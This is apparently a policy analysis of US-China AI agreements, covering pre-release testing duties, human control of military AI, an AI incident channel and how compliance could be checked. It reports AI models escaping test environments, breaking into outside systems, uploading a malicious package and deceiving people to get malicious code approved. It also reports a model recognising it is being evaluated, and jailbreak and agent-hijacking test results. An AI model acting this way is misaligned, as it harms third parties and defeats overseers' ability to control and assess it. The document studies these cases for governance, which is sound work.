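A duty to test AI systems and keep the results secret would change almost nothing in either country. The United States could point to its voluntary reviews and China to its filing system, and neither would have to look for the dangers that worry the other. Each country would also judge its own compliance, so a breach would be hard to prove. The duty might still help officials who want to protect testing budgets, or give the two sides a reason to meet.

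A tighter version could still keep results secret:

> Before a developer releases its most capable model or publishes its weights, each party shall ensure that testers outside the team that built the model assess how much it could help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They shall test it with and without its safeguards. The party shall record any serious finding and how it responded. Within 30 days after release, it shall tell the other party which model it tested, for which dangers and on what dates. Neither party need share its methods or results.

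A duty to test would make voluntary reviews mandatory in the United States. The June order does not give the administration the power to do this, so it would probably need a new law. The administration would also have to add biological and chemical weapons to a federal process that now focuses on hacking, and make some agency responsible for confirming each test. The leading companies would have less to change because they already look for most of these dangers. Their own separate testing teams could run the tests, since the clause does not require government testers.

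China already has a mandatory testing process, but it covers what models say and would have to expand to cover what they can help people do. The Cyberspace Administration of China would need technical help from bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Companies that publish weights would have to finish the tests before release, including tests of the model without its safeguards, which might delay each flagship model by a few weeks. They could still release their many smaller models without these tests.

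Under the tight clause, both governments could still release a model that failed its test, and a company could avoid the duty by using its best model only internally. Even so, the clause would require new legal powers in the United States and new technical capacity in China. If the whole text proved too demanding, negotiators could take the loose clause and add only the list of dangers. A test for forbidden content would then no longer count as a test for help with weapons, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its models.

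## What does a shared promise of human control commit each side to?

The clearest promise the United States and China have made about AI concerns nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that wording. Two years later, after Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, an American official described a much wider promise about military AI, but the official Chinese account does not mention it. Both promises leave open what a person must do for a weapon to count as under human control.

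### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Two technology officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

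McGuire's contrast between American experts and Chinese diplomats is true of the people in charge, but Yang also brought officials from China's science, industry and internet agencies. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions.

Outside the Geneva talks, American officials were also seeking a promise about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. At a conference in Seoul that September, about 60 countries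 endorsed a document on military AI that called for human control over nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it.

The sentence that Xi accepted in Lima two months later covers less than the Seoul document or existing American policy. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima sentence covers only the decision. If software reports 200 incoming missiles, recommends a response and leaves a president six minutes to choose, a president who follows the recommendation meets the Lima requirement, because a human made the decision. The American policy would also require a human to take part in producing the warning. China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it was narrower, though it could have had other reasons for rejecting the Seoul document.

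### A hard bargain or an easy promise

The events of 2024 support the view that China was sceptical and the Lima statement was hard to secure. Within seven months, China had ignored a public appeal, broken off arms control talks and declined to endorse a similar text. Chinese leaders had reason to worry that any joint statement on nuclear weapons would lead to demands for wider talks about their arsenal.

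MacCarthy and Schonander think instead that each government affirmed a policy it already favoured, and that the diplomats negotiated only the announcement. Neither government was known to be planning to let software launch nuclear weapons. The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, so it is unlikely to want a machine to control the most destructive weapons. Neither government announced any change to its nuclear forces after Lima.

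Both readings can be true, since states may struggle to agree on a promise even when it is easy to keep. The United States had about 3,700 nuclear warheads at the time and China an estimated 600, yet both could accept the same wording because neither had to change anything. The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence that unequal states will accept equal duties that require them to change what they do. It still has some value because a later government that automated the decision to launch would contradict its country's published statement.

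### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump did not expect new limits on AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), he wanted to leave superintelligence (his administration's preferred term for AI) "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same. Xi was already calling for AI to remain under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two leaders did agree on a channel for AI incidents.

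Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. In the CNBC interview that AsiaOne reported, he described the agreement in three ways:

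- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for superintelligence.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version could cover a single shot, while the second leaves out minor actions. The third covers only the start of a major operation, so software could choose the targets once a general had given the order to begin. The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. The administration uses it for AI in general, but a government could later argue that the promise does not apply to an ordinary automated weapon because it is not superintelligent.

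The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed, though it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. After the September summit, the Chinese side had published a numbered list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If Chinese officials had regarded human control of military AI as an agreed outcome in November, they could easily have said so.

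By late November, neither side had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. He was in Shenzhen for the summit, and leaders often agree on things in private that their officials leave out of public accounts. But he had a political reason to present the trip as a success, and he called the agreement one of its major achievements. According to the news site ChinaTechNews.com, nine days before the summit he had spoken only of exchanging best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which is a much weaker commitment than a rule about military operations.

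Xi's words are broader than Bessent's because they apply to all AI, including civilian systems. When MiniMax's M4 escaped its test environment, the company lost control of it in Xi's sense. Bessent's promise would not cover that episode, because no armed force was involved. Two governments could both support "human control" while one was thinking mainly of weapons and the other of AI that escapes its developers' control.

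### Three kinds of control over one air-defence battery

Even if both governments meant only weapons, they could disagree about what the human has to do. The American Patriot, for example, is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks approaching objects and its software classifies them. The crew can require a person to approve each launch, or let the system fire automatically while they watch.

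| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Authorises every launch | The battery does not fire |
| Supervising with a veto | Watches and can stop a launch | The battery fires |
| Setting rules in advance | Decides beforehand which objects, area and hours the system may cover | The battery fires at anything that fits the rules |

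Suppose twelve missiles appear 60 kilometres away, each travelling one kilometre a second. They will arrive in a minute. If an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, she can approve at most six interceptor launches, so at least six missiles will get through, and probably more because the interceptors also need time to fly.

With a veto, the battery can fire at all twelve, but the operator still has time to check only six, so the system fires at the other six unchecked. If the commander has set rules in advance, nobody needs to look at any of the twelve, because the human decision came hours earlier. A government could call all three arrangements human control, although a person judges each target only in the first.

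Requiring a human to approve each launch also does not guarantee good judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The software had wrongly classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had little time or information to question the classification, relied on it and fired. Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the weapons analyst Paul Scharre describes how officers had ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The officers had not realised that their order would lead to a launch.

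Existing policy in both countries seems to allow automatic air defence. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the directive's special senior review.

In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China said that an acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous if it always remained under human control, which included people being able to suspend it at any time. A Patriot in automatic mode with an operator watching would probably satisfy both policies. A promise of "human control" that doesn't define the term would therefore let each military decide for itself how much control is enough, much like a self-judging clause.

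### Who would give up more

A stricter promise, requiring a person to approve every attack, would place a greater burden on the military with more automated weapons. If it had 10,000 armed drones and the other had 1,000, it would need ten times as many operators for each drone to attack as often. The state with better AI might also lose more of its advantage, because it could trust its software with tasks that the other side's commanders would want a person to check anyway.

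A weaker military may depend more on automation because it has too few trained crews to staff every weapon, or because it expects the enemy to jam its radios and destroy its satellites. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can't attack once it loses its link to that person. A rule requiring such approval would apply to both sides but mostly hurt the one that lost its communications first. Letting a commander set the rules for firing before the drone takes off would reduce this problem, but nobody could call off an attack if circumstances changed after the link was lost.

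The state that leads in AI may be weaker in some other respect. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said it would help overcome China's greatest advantage, its larger number of ships, missiles and people. The United States thus wanted automation to offset a military disadvantage, the reason usually given for weaker states, even though it was ahead in AI. In a war near Taiwan, a strict approval rule might hamper the American military more than the Chinese one.

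A state that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in a first strike is probably under more pressure to automate its nuclear forces. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible if an American attack killed its leadership, but officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision to launch.

The Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to judge a warning, as American presidents already do. The Lima statement would still require a human to decide, but it would not give that person more time or better information.

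It is therefore hard to say which country would carry the larger burden, because that depends on the weapon, the place and whose communications survive. This uncertainty might help negotiators, since neither side could be sure that a shared rule favoured the other. It could also lead both militaries to oppose any rule stricter than their current practice.

### What outsiders could observe

A satellite photograph can show a missile battery's radar and launchers but not whether its crew has selected automatic mode. An inspector at the battery could see that automatic mode was off, but the crew could turn it on after she left. A decision to use nuclear weapons is even harder to observe, because it takes place in conversations and secure messages among a few people.

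Outsiders could learn more from how forces behave. If one operator is in charge of a hundred drones that attack separate targets within a minute, she cannot have considered each target. Foreign militaries could watch exercises for similar ratios of operators to attacks, and for reactions too fast for a person to have approved. This evidence can rule out human approval of each action, but it cannot show whether a person was supervising with a veto or the system was following rules set in advance. A slow reaction would not prove much either, because software can be programmed to delay.

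Published rules and accident reports would also help, though more is available about the United States. The Pentagon's directive is public, and Congress can question officials about how they apply it. Britain published its findings on the Tornado, including the problems with the Patriot's software and training. China publishes much less about how its forces operate, so foreigners would have more trouble noticing if they broke a promise. An equal promise of human control could therefore expose American conduct to more criticism even if both militaries behaved the same way.

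The first thing to look for is a written version of the promise that Bessent described. Trump and Xi could produce one at the G20 summit in Miami, where they were due to meet again in mid-December. The text would show whether the promise applied to "any" military decision or only to "major" operations, and whether the Chinese version used the same word.

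## How would an AI incident channel work between unequal powers?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would count as an incident. These details matter because the two countries would have different things to report. American laboratories build the models most likely to do something new and dangerous, while people around the world run Chinese open-weight models without telling anyone in China.

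### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed this on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but he mentioned only developing and governing the technology, not a warning system.

The two governments left the subject mainly to their trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University, these teams already met often, and the AI talks were likely to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. In July the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

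In New York on September 20, Bessent proposed that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on chips, contrary to the prediction in the Fudan analysis.

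Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted. Their trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they covered AI. On September 24, China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, connects the proposal to a near-accident. It retells a September 18 CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it.

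Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN's story, but neither government has linked the two. In July, American officials were already planning the September talks on AI, so the story cannot be the reason for the talks, though it may have made a warning system easier to justify.

### Two versions of one agreement

After the Washington summit ended on September 25, each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the AI passages from both.

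| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
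| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout its account. Although the two accounts probably cover the same systems, a detailed agreement would need a shared definition. An official could argue that "super intelligence" did not include the model involved in an incident, as with Bessent's promise about military decisions. "AI" is too broad, because it also covers systems such as spam filters.

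The difference between the American "by" and the Chinese "in" is small. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording, and a meeting in December would satisfy neither.

ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes Bessent proposing a "notification mechanism", but both governments then wrote "communication channel". A notification mechanism implies that somebody has to send a notice, whereas a government can keep a communication channel open without sending anything. The change may be only a matter of drafting, but in November Bessent again described a way for either government to notify the other swiftly. The Americans may therefore expect China to send notices, though it has not accepted that duty in writing.

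### The November dialogue

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the promised dialogue. But on November 24, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

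The channel remained undefined. Just before the summit, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff it, what threshold would trigger an alert or what either side should do after one. In AsiaOne's published version of the interview he gave on his return, Bessent discussed military decisions and chip sales but did not mention the channel.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents were friendly, though their dispute over AI chips continued. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

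### What a working channel needs

A channel needs people who can answer it at any hour. Washington and Beijing are twelve hours apart in summer and thirteen in winter, so their office hours never overlap. If an American official sent a warning at 5 p.m. on a Friday in July, it would reach Beijing at 5 a.m. on Saturday. Without weekend staff, nobody would read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 52 hours later.

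The contacts also need enough authority to reply. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI talks for their countries, but neither is likely to handle a night-time call about a malicious file. Huxiu reported in September that China had not clearly said who would take charge of the line, and the 2008 defence link showed that even naming a contact is not enough.

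The two governments would then have to define an incident and decide how serious one must be to report. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* says that CLTR, a British research organisation, counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. That is about ten a day, and reporting them all would make the serious ones hard to find. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

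The cargo ship case shows how much the definition of an incident matters. If the definition covers only AI systems escaping or breaking into computers, the chatbot's mistake would not count, even though it brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. If the definition included military errors, the United States would have had to tell China that it had nearly boarded the ship on a chatbot's advice. Few militaries would volunteer that information.

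According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides that an incident is a serious national security threat. China insists on reciprocity so that neither side can set the definition alone. Lawder reported that Bessent gave Chinese officials some reason for concern in May, when he said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safeguards and then roll them out to the world.

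A fixed message format would save time and help officials avoid revealing more than they intended. A first alert might read:

> At 14:20 GMT we learned that an AI system developed in our country had placed a harmful file in a public software library. Our government did not order this. Users in your country may have copies of the file. Its name and digital fingerprint are attached. The developer has disconnected the system. We will send more information within 24 hours.

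This message would help the other government find the file and tell it that the incident was not an attack. It does not name the model or explain how it worked. The recipient might not believe the denial, but without one it would have to guess whether it had been attacked.

The recipient should also have to answer. It could confirm within an hour that it had received the alert, then reply within a day, even if only to say it was still investigating. The 2008 defence link allows 48 hours or more, which would be too long for a file that is spreading.

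Finally, the parties would need limits on how they use what they learn. If an alert described an unrepaired security flaw that a model had exploited, the recipient's intelligence services could exploit it too. The parties could promise to use alerts only for defence, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping its promise, so it would be safer to leave such details out of the first message.

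They could also agree not to treat an alert as an admission of fault or as grounds for sanctions. Xiao also suggests using the channel to report vulnerabilities in AI systems. Such a channel could have let officials raise an alleged backdoor in Claude privately before a Chinese government database listed it that summer.

### The Claude break-ins under three thresholds

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

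In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

If the channel had existed that summer, the American government's duty to warn China would have depended on the threshold.

| Threshold | Would Washington have to warn Beijing? | When? | What would the warning reveal? |
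|---|---|---|---|
| The sender considers the incident a serious threat to national security | Probably not, unless a model reached a sensitive system | Once officials had made that judgement, possibly weeks later | That Washington considers the incident grave |
| The incident could damage systems in the other country | Yes for the malicious package. For the other incidents, only if they put Chinese systems at risk | As soon as officials saw that the damage could spread | The package's name and how to remove it |
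| An advanced model acts on real outside systems without permission | Yes, in all four cases | Within a fixed period, such as 72 hours | Which model broke in, what it could do and how its test went wrong |

The national security threshold is closest to Bessent's proposal. If each government judged its own incidents, American officials could classify all four as a company's testing mistakes and not report them. China would have no good way to show that the United States had broken the agreement.

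The threshold based on damage abroad would have produced the most useful warning. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers downloaded the malicious package 50 times an hour and one download in twenty was in China. There would be 10 copies in China after four hours and 600 after ten days. The site's operator could remove the package faster than two governments could exchange messages, but this would not delete copies already downloaded, and a warning would help Chinese companies find theirs.

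The broadest threshold would reveal the most. Beijing might learn from a warning about an unreleased model that the model existed and what it could do. For the incidents Anthropic disclosed, however, the warning would have given Beijing information that was about to become public. Its value would have depended on how long before publication it arrived and whether Chinese officials could ask questions.

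A deadline for governments can also fail if companies have longer to report. California's SB 53 gives large developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, though not every break-in during a test would qualify. Suppose a company waited fifteen days before telling federal officials, who then had 72 hours to warn China. Beijing might hear eighteen days after the company discovered the break-in, even if everyone met their deadlines. An agreement could prevent this by setting a deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an incident. Each country would then have to require its companies to report quickly.

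The threshold based on damage abroad seems the best place to start. It would give the other country what it needs to protect itself without revealing much about the model. However, a model that escaped its developer's control could go unreported because it had harmed only systems at home. The governments could discuss such cases later, at regular meetings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

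### Who would disclose more

The United States would probably send more alerts about its own models. Besides Anthropic's four incidents, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. News emerged in August that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

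MiniMax's M4 also escaped its test environment, but it attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. China would not have had to report the incident under the threshold based on damage abroad. Under the broadest threshold, China's obligation to report would depend on whether MiniMax's own network counted as an outside system.

The difference in known incidents between American and Chinese companies may be larger than the difference in actual ones. American companies publish more about their tests, and Chinese companies may have had accidents that they kept private. If so, a strict duty to report would require a bigger change from Chinese companies.

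Incidents with open-weight models are harder for the developer's government to see. Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into an American hospital's network. The group runs the model on its own computers, so the developer has no record of what happened and the Chinese government may never hear of it. American investigators might work out which model the group used, and the United States would then have to tell China.

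Many people outside China use these models. According to Huxiu, Chinese models processed about three times as much text as American ones in September on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models. That figure excludes customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of total use. But Chinese models clearly have enough users for misuse abroad to be a practical problem. Bessent said in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

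He has also said the alerts would cover serious incidents involving a government's own models. For open-weight models, this would make China responsible for reporting events it cannot see. If each government had to report only incidents it knew about, China could comply without reporting most misuse abroad. A better rule would let either side raise an incident involving any model and require the other to answer questions about it. The United States would then have to send most of the notifications, while China would have to answer more of the questions. For instance, the Americans might ask whether a Chinese developer knew of a way to detect altered copies of its model.

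Chinese commentators seem more interested in a strict duty to report incidents than their government's record on transparency would suggest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that China and the United States first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

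Neither government's September text sets consequences for failing to report an incident. According to the post, without reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. China would also have a more immediate reason to want a duty to report, because most reports of frontier incidents would come from the United States, and Washington might object on those grounds.

### Starting with emergency contact points

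Xiao proposes that each country start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which would be simpler than building a full alert system. The two governments could develop more formal crisis procedures as their talks progressed. She would eventually like the channel to cover unexpected behaviour by advanced models, major cyber incidents involving AI and large failures that affect critical infrastructure.

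She favors starting small because of what she calls an "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand the most advanced models work mainly in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic's staff would have known what the models had done, but only American officials could have spoken to Beijing on behalf of the United States. If Chinese officials had asked whether a model was still running, the American contact would have had to ask Anthropic.

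The contact points would therefore work better if each agency also had a list of people to call at the leading laboratories. Each government would have to arrange this at home. American officials would need to persuade companies to cooperate, even though the companies might fear new restrictions after reporting a mistake. Chinese officials would have to choose an agency to answer and let its staff speak to the Americans without waiting for approval at every step.

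Companies and technical experts can sometimes act before governments do. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it, and because the model was already public, people could use it without waiting for the two governments to negotiate. OpenAI has since called for secure channels that would include operators of critical infrastructure as well as governments, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

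Officials could start using contact points before their governments agree on what counts as an incident. The contact points would not settle that dispute, and either government could leave a message unanswered. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The contacts could build one by exchanging a test message every month at an unannounced hour and sometimes working through an invented incident. After a year, each government would know how long the other usually took to answer and whether the person who replied could explain anything.

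## Can such promises be checked, and do they change conduct?

Either government can check an incident channel by sending a message and timing the reply. A promise to test AI models is harder to check, because the testing happens inside companies and the two sides may have agreed to keep the results secret. American officials can still test China's open-weight models themselves, but Chinese officials would depend more on what American companies or outside evaluators chose to tell them.

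### Testing a rival's published models

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the testers ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' online services. That can only apply to the open-weight models, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights.

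The largest safety differences between DeepSeek's models and the American ones were in how easily an attacker could manipulate them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The American models responded to 8 percent. CAISI also tried to hijack agents by giving them malicious instructions during a user's task, and those based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

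If China had already promised to test its models before release, the 94 percent figure would not prove that it had broken that promise. DeepSeek might have found the same weakness and released the model anyway, which a promise only to test would allow, or it might never have looked for it. CAISI's tests could not show which had happened, but they gave American officials the kind of result that a secrecy clause would have let China withhold.

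Repeated tests can also show whether a country's models are getting safer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that required building working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

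Developers' figures can mislead without being false. In May 2026 CAISI published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which were fixed in advance and included unpublished tasks, V4 performed like an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores, which suggests that the difference came from the choice of tests. If two governments exchanged results, each could make its own models look more capable by choosing favorable tests.

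American officials can also share this work with allies. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Tests of published weights have limits. CAISI warns that a developer's online service may behave differently from the downloaded model, especially on safeguards. A model could also behave well until it received a trigger, such as a code phrase that no tester thought to try. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If Chinese companies continue to delay or restrict the release of their best models, American testers will also lose some of their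 access to weights.

Chinese officials have reason to distrust the results too. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". Chinese researchers can rerun the evaluation's public benchmarks on the same weights, but not its private benchmarks.

### What outsiders can learn about closed American models

Chinese testers see only the public versions of American models. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it measured the American models' abilities with some safeguards switched off. A tester without that access often couldn't tell whether a model lacked an ability or a filter had blocked it.

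American companies publish more about how they test. OpenAI has described the outside tests it arranged for GPT-5, which covered hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with technology risks, OpenAI said it had worked on testing with the American and British government institutes and three private groups. It also said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

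Apollo Research, a London-based organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It found much less misbehaviour than in earlier models but was not sure the improvement was real, because Argon often recognised it was being tested. In its written reasoning, the model wrote a greeting to "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an honest tester with good access can still reach the wrong conclusion.

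Companies choose what to publish, and they leave out important details. METR (2025), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counted as highly capable, and told METR that it used "a holistic process". Without published criteria, a company can test thoroughly and still decide afterwards what counts as a pass. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on disclosure, gave OpenAI no credit on one measure because it had not named its largest public sources of training data.

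A promise to test concerns the developer's work. American companies tend to publish about their work, so American compliance would be easier to assess than Chinese compliance, as long as China believed what they published.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside evaluator can read a company's confidential records and then tell the public whether the company did what it promised. In 2026 American companies began to let such evaluators work in their offices. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (mentioned in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), they had pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. That October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez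 Anthropic* (2026). In November OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The table compares three of these arrangements. The details come from METR's first report on Anthropic, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and later posts.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | What the company may keep out of the public report | What the evaluator may still tell the public |
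|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, over eleven weeks | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals weaken its conclusions |
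| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can confirm without handing over the evidence. To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power and AI use, and they took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

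METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, but they know to what extent they are doing so.

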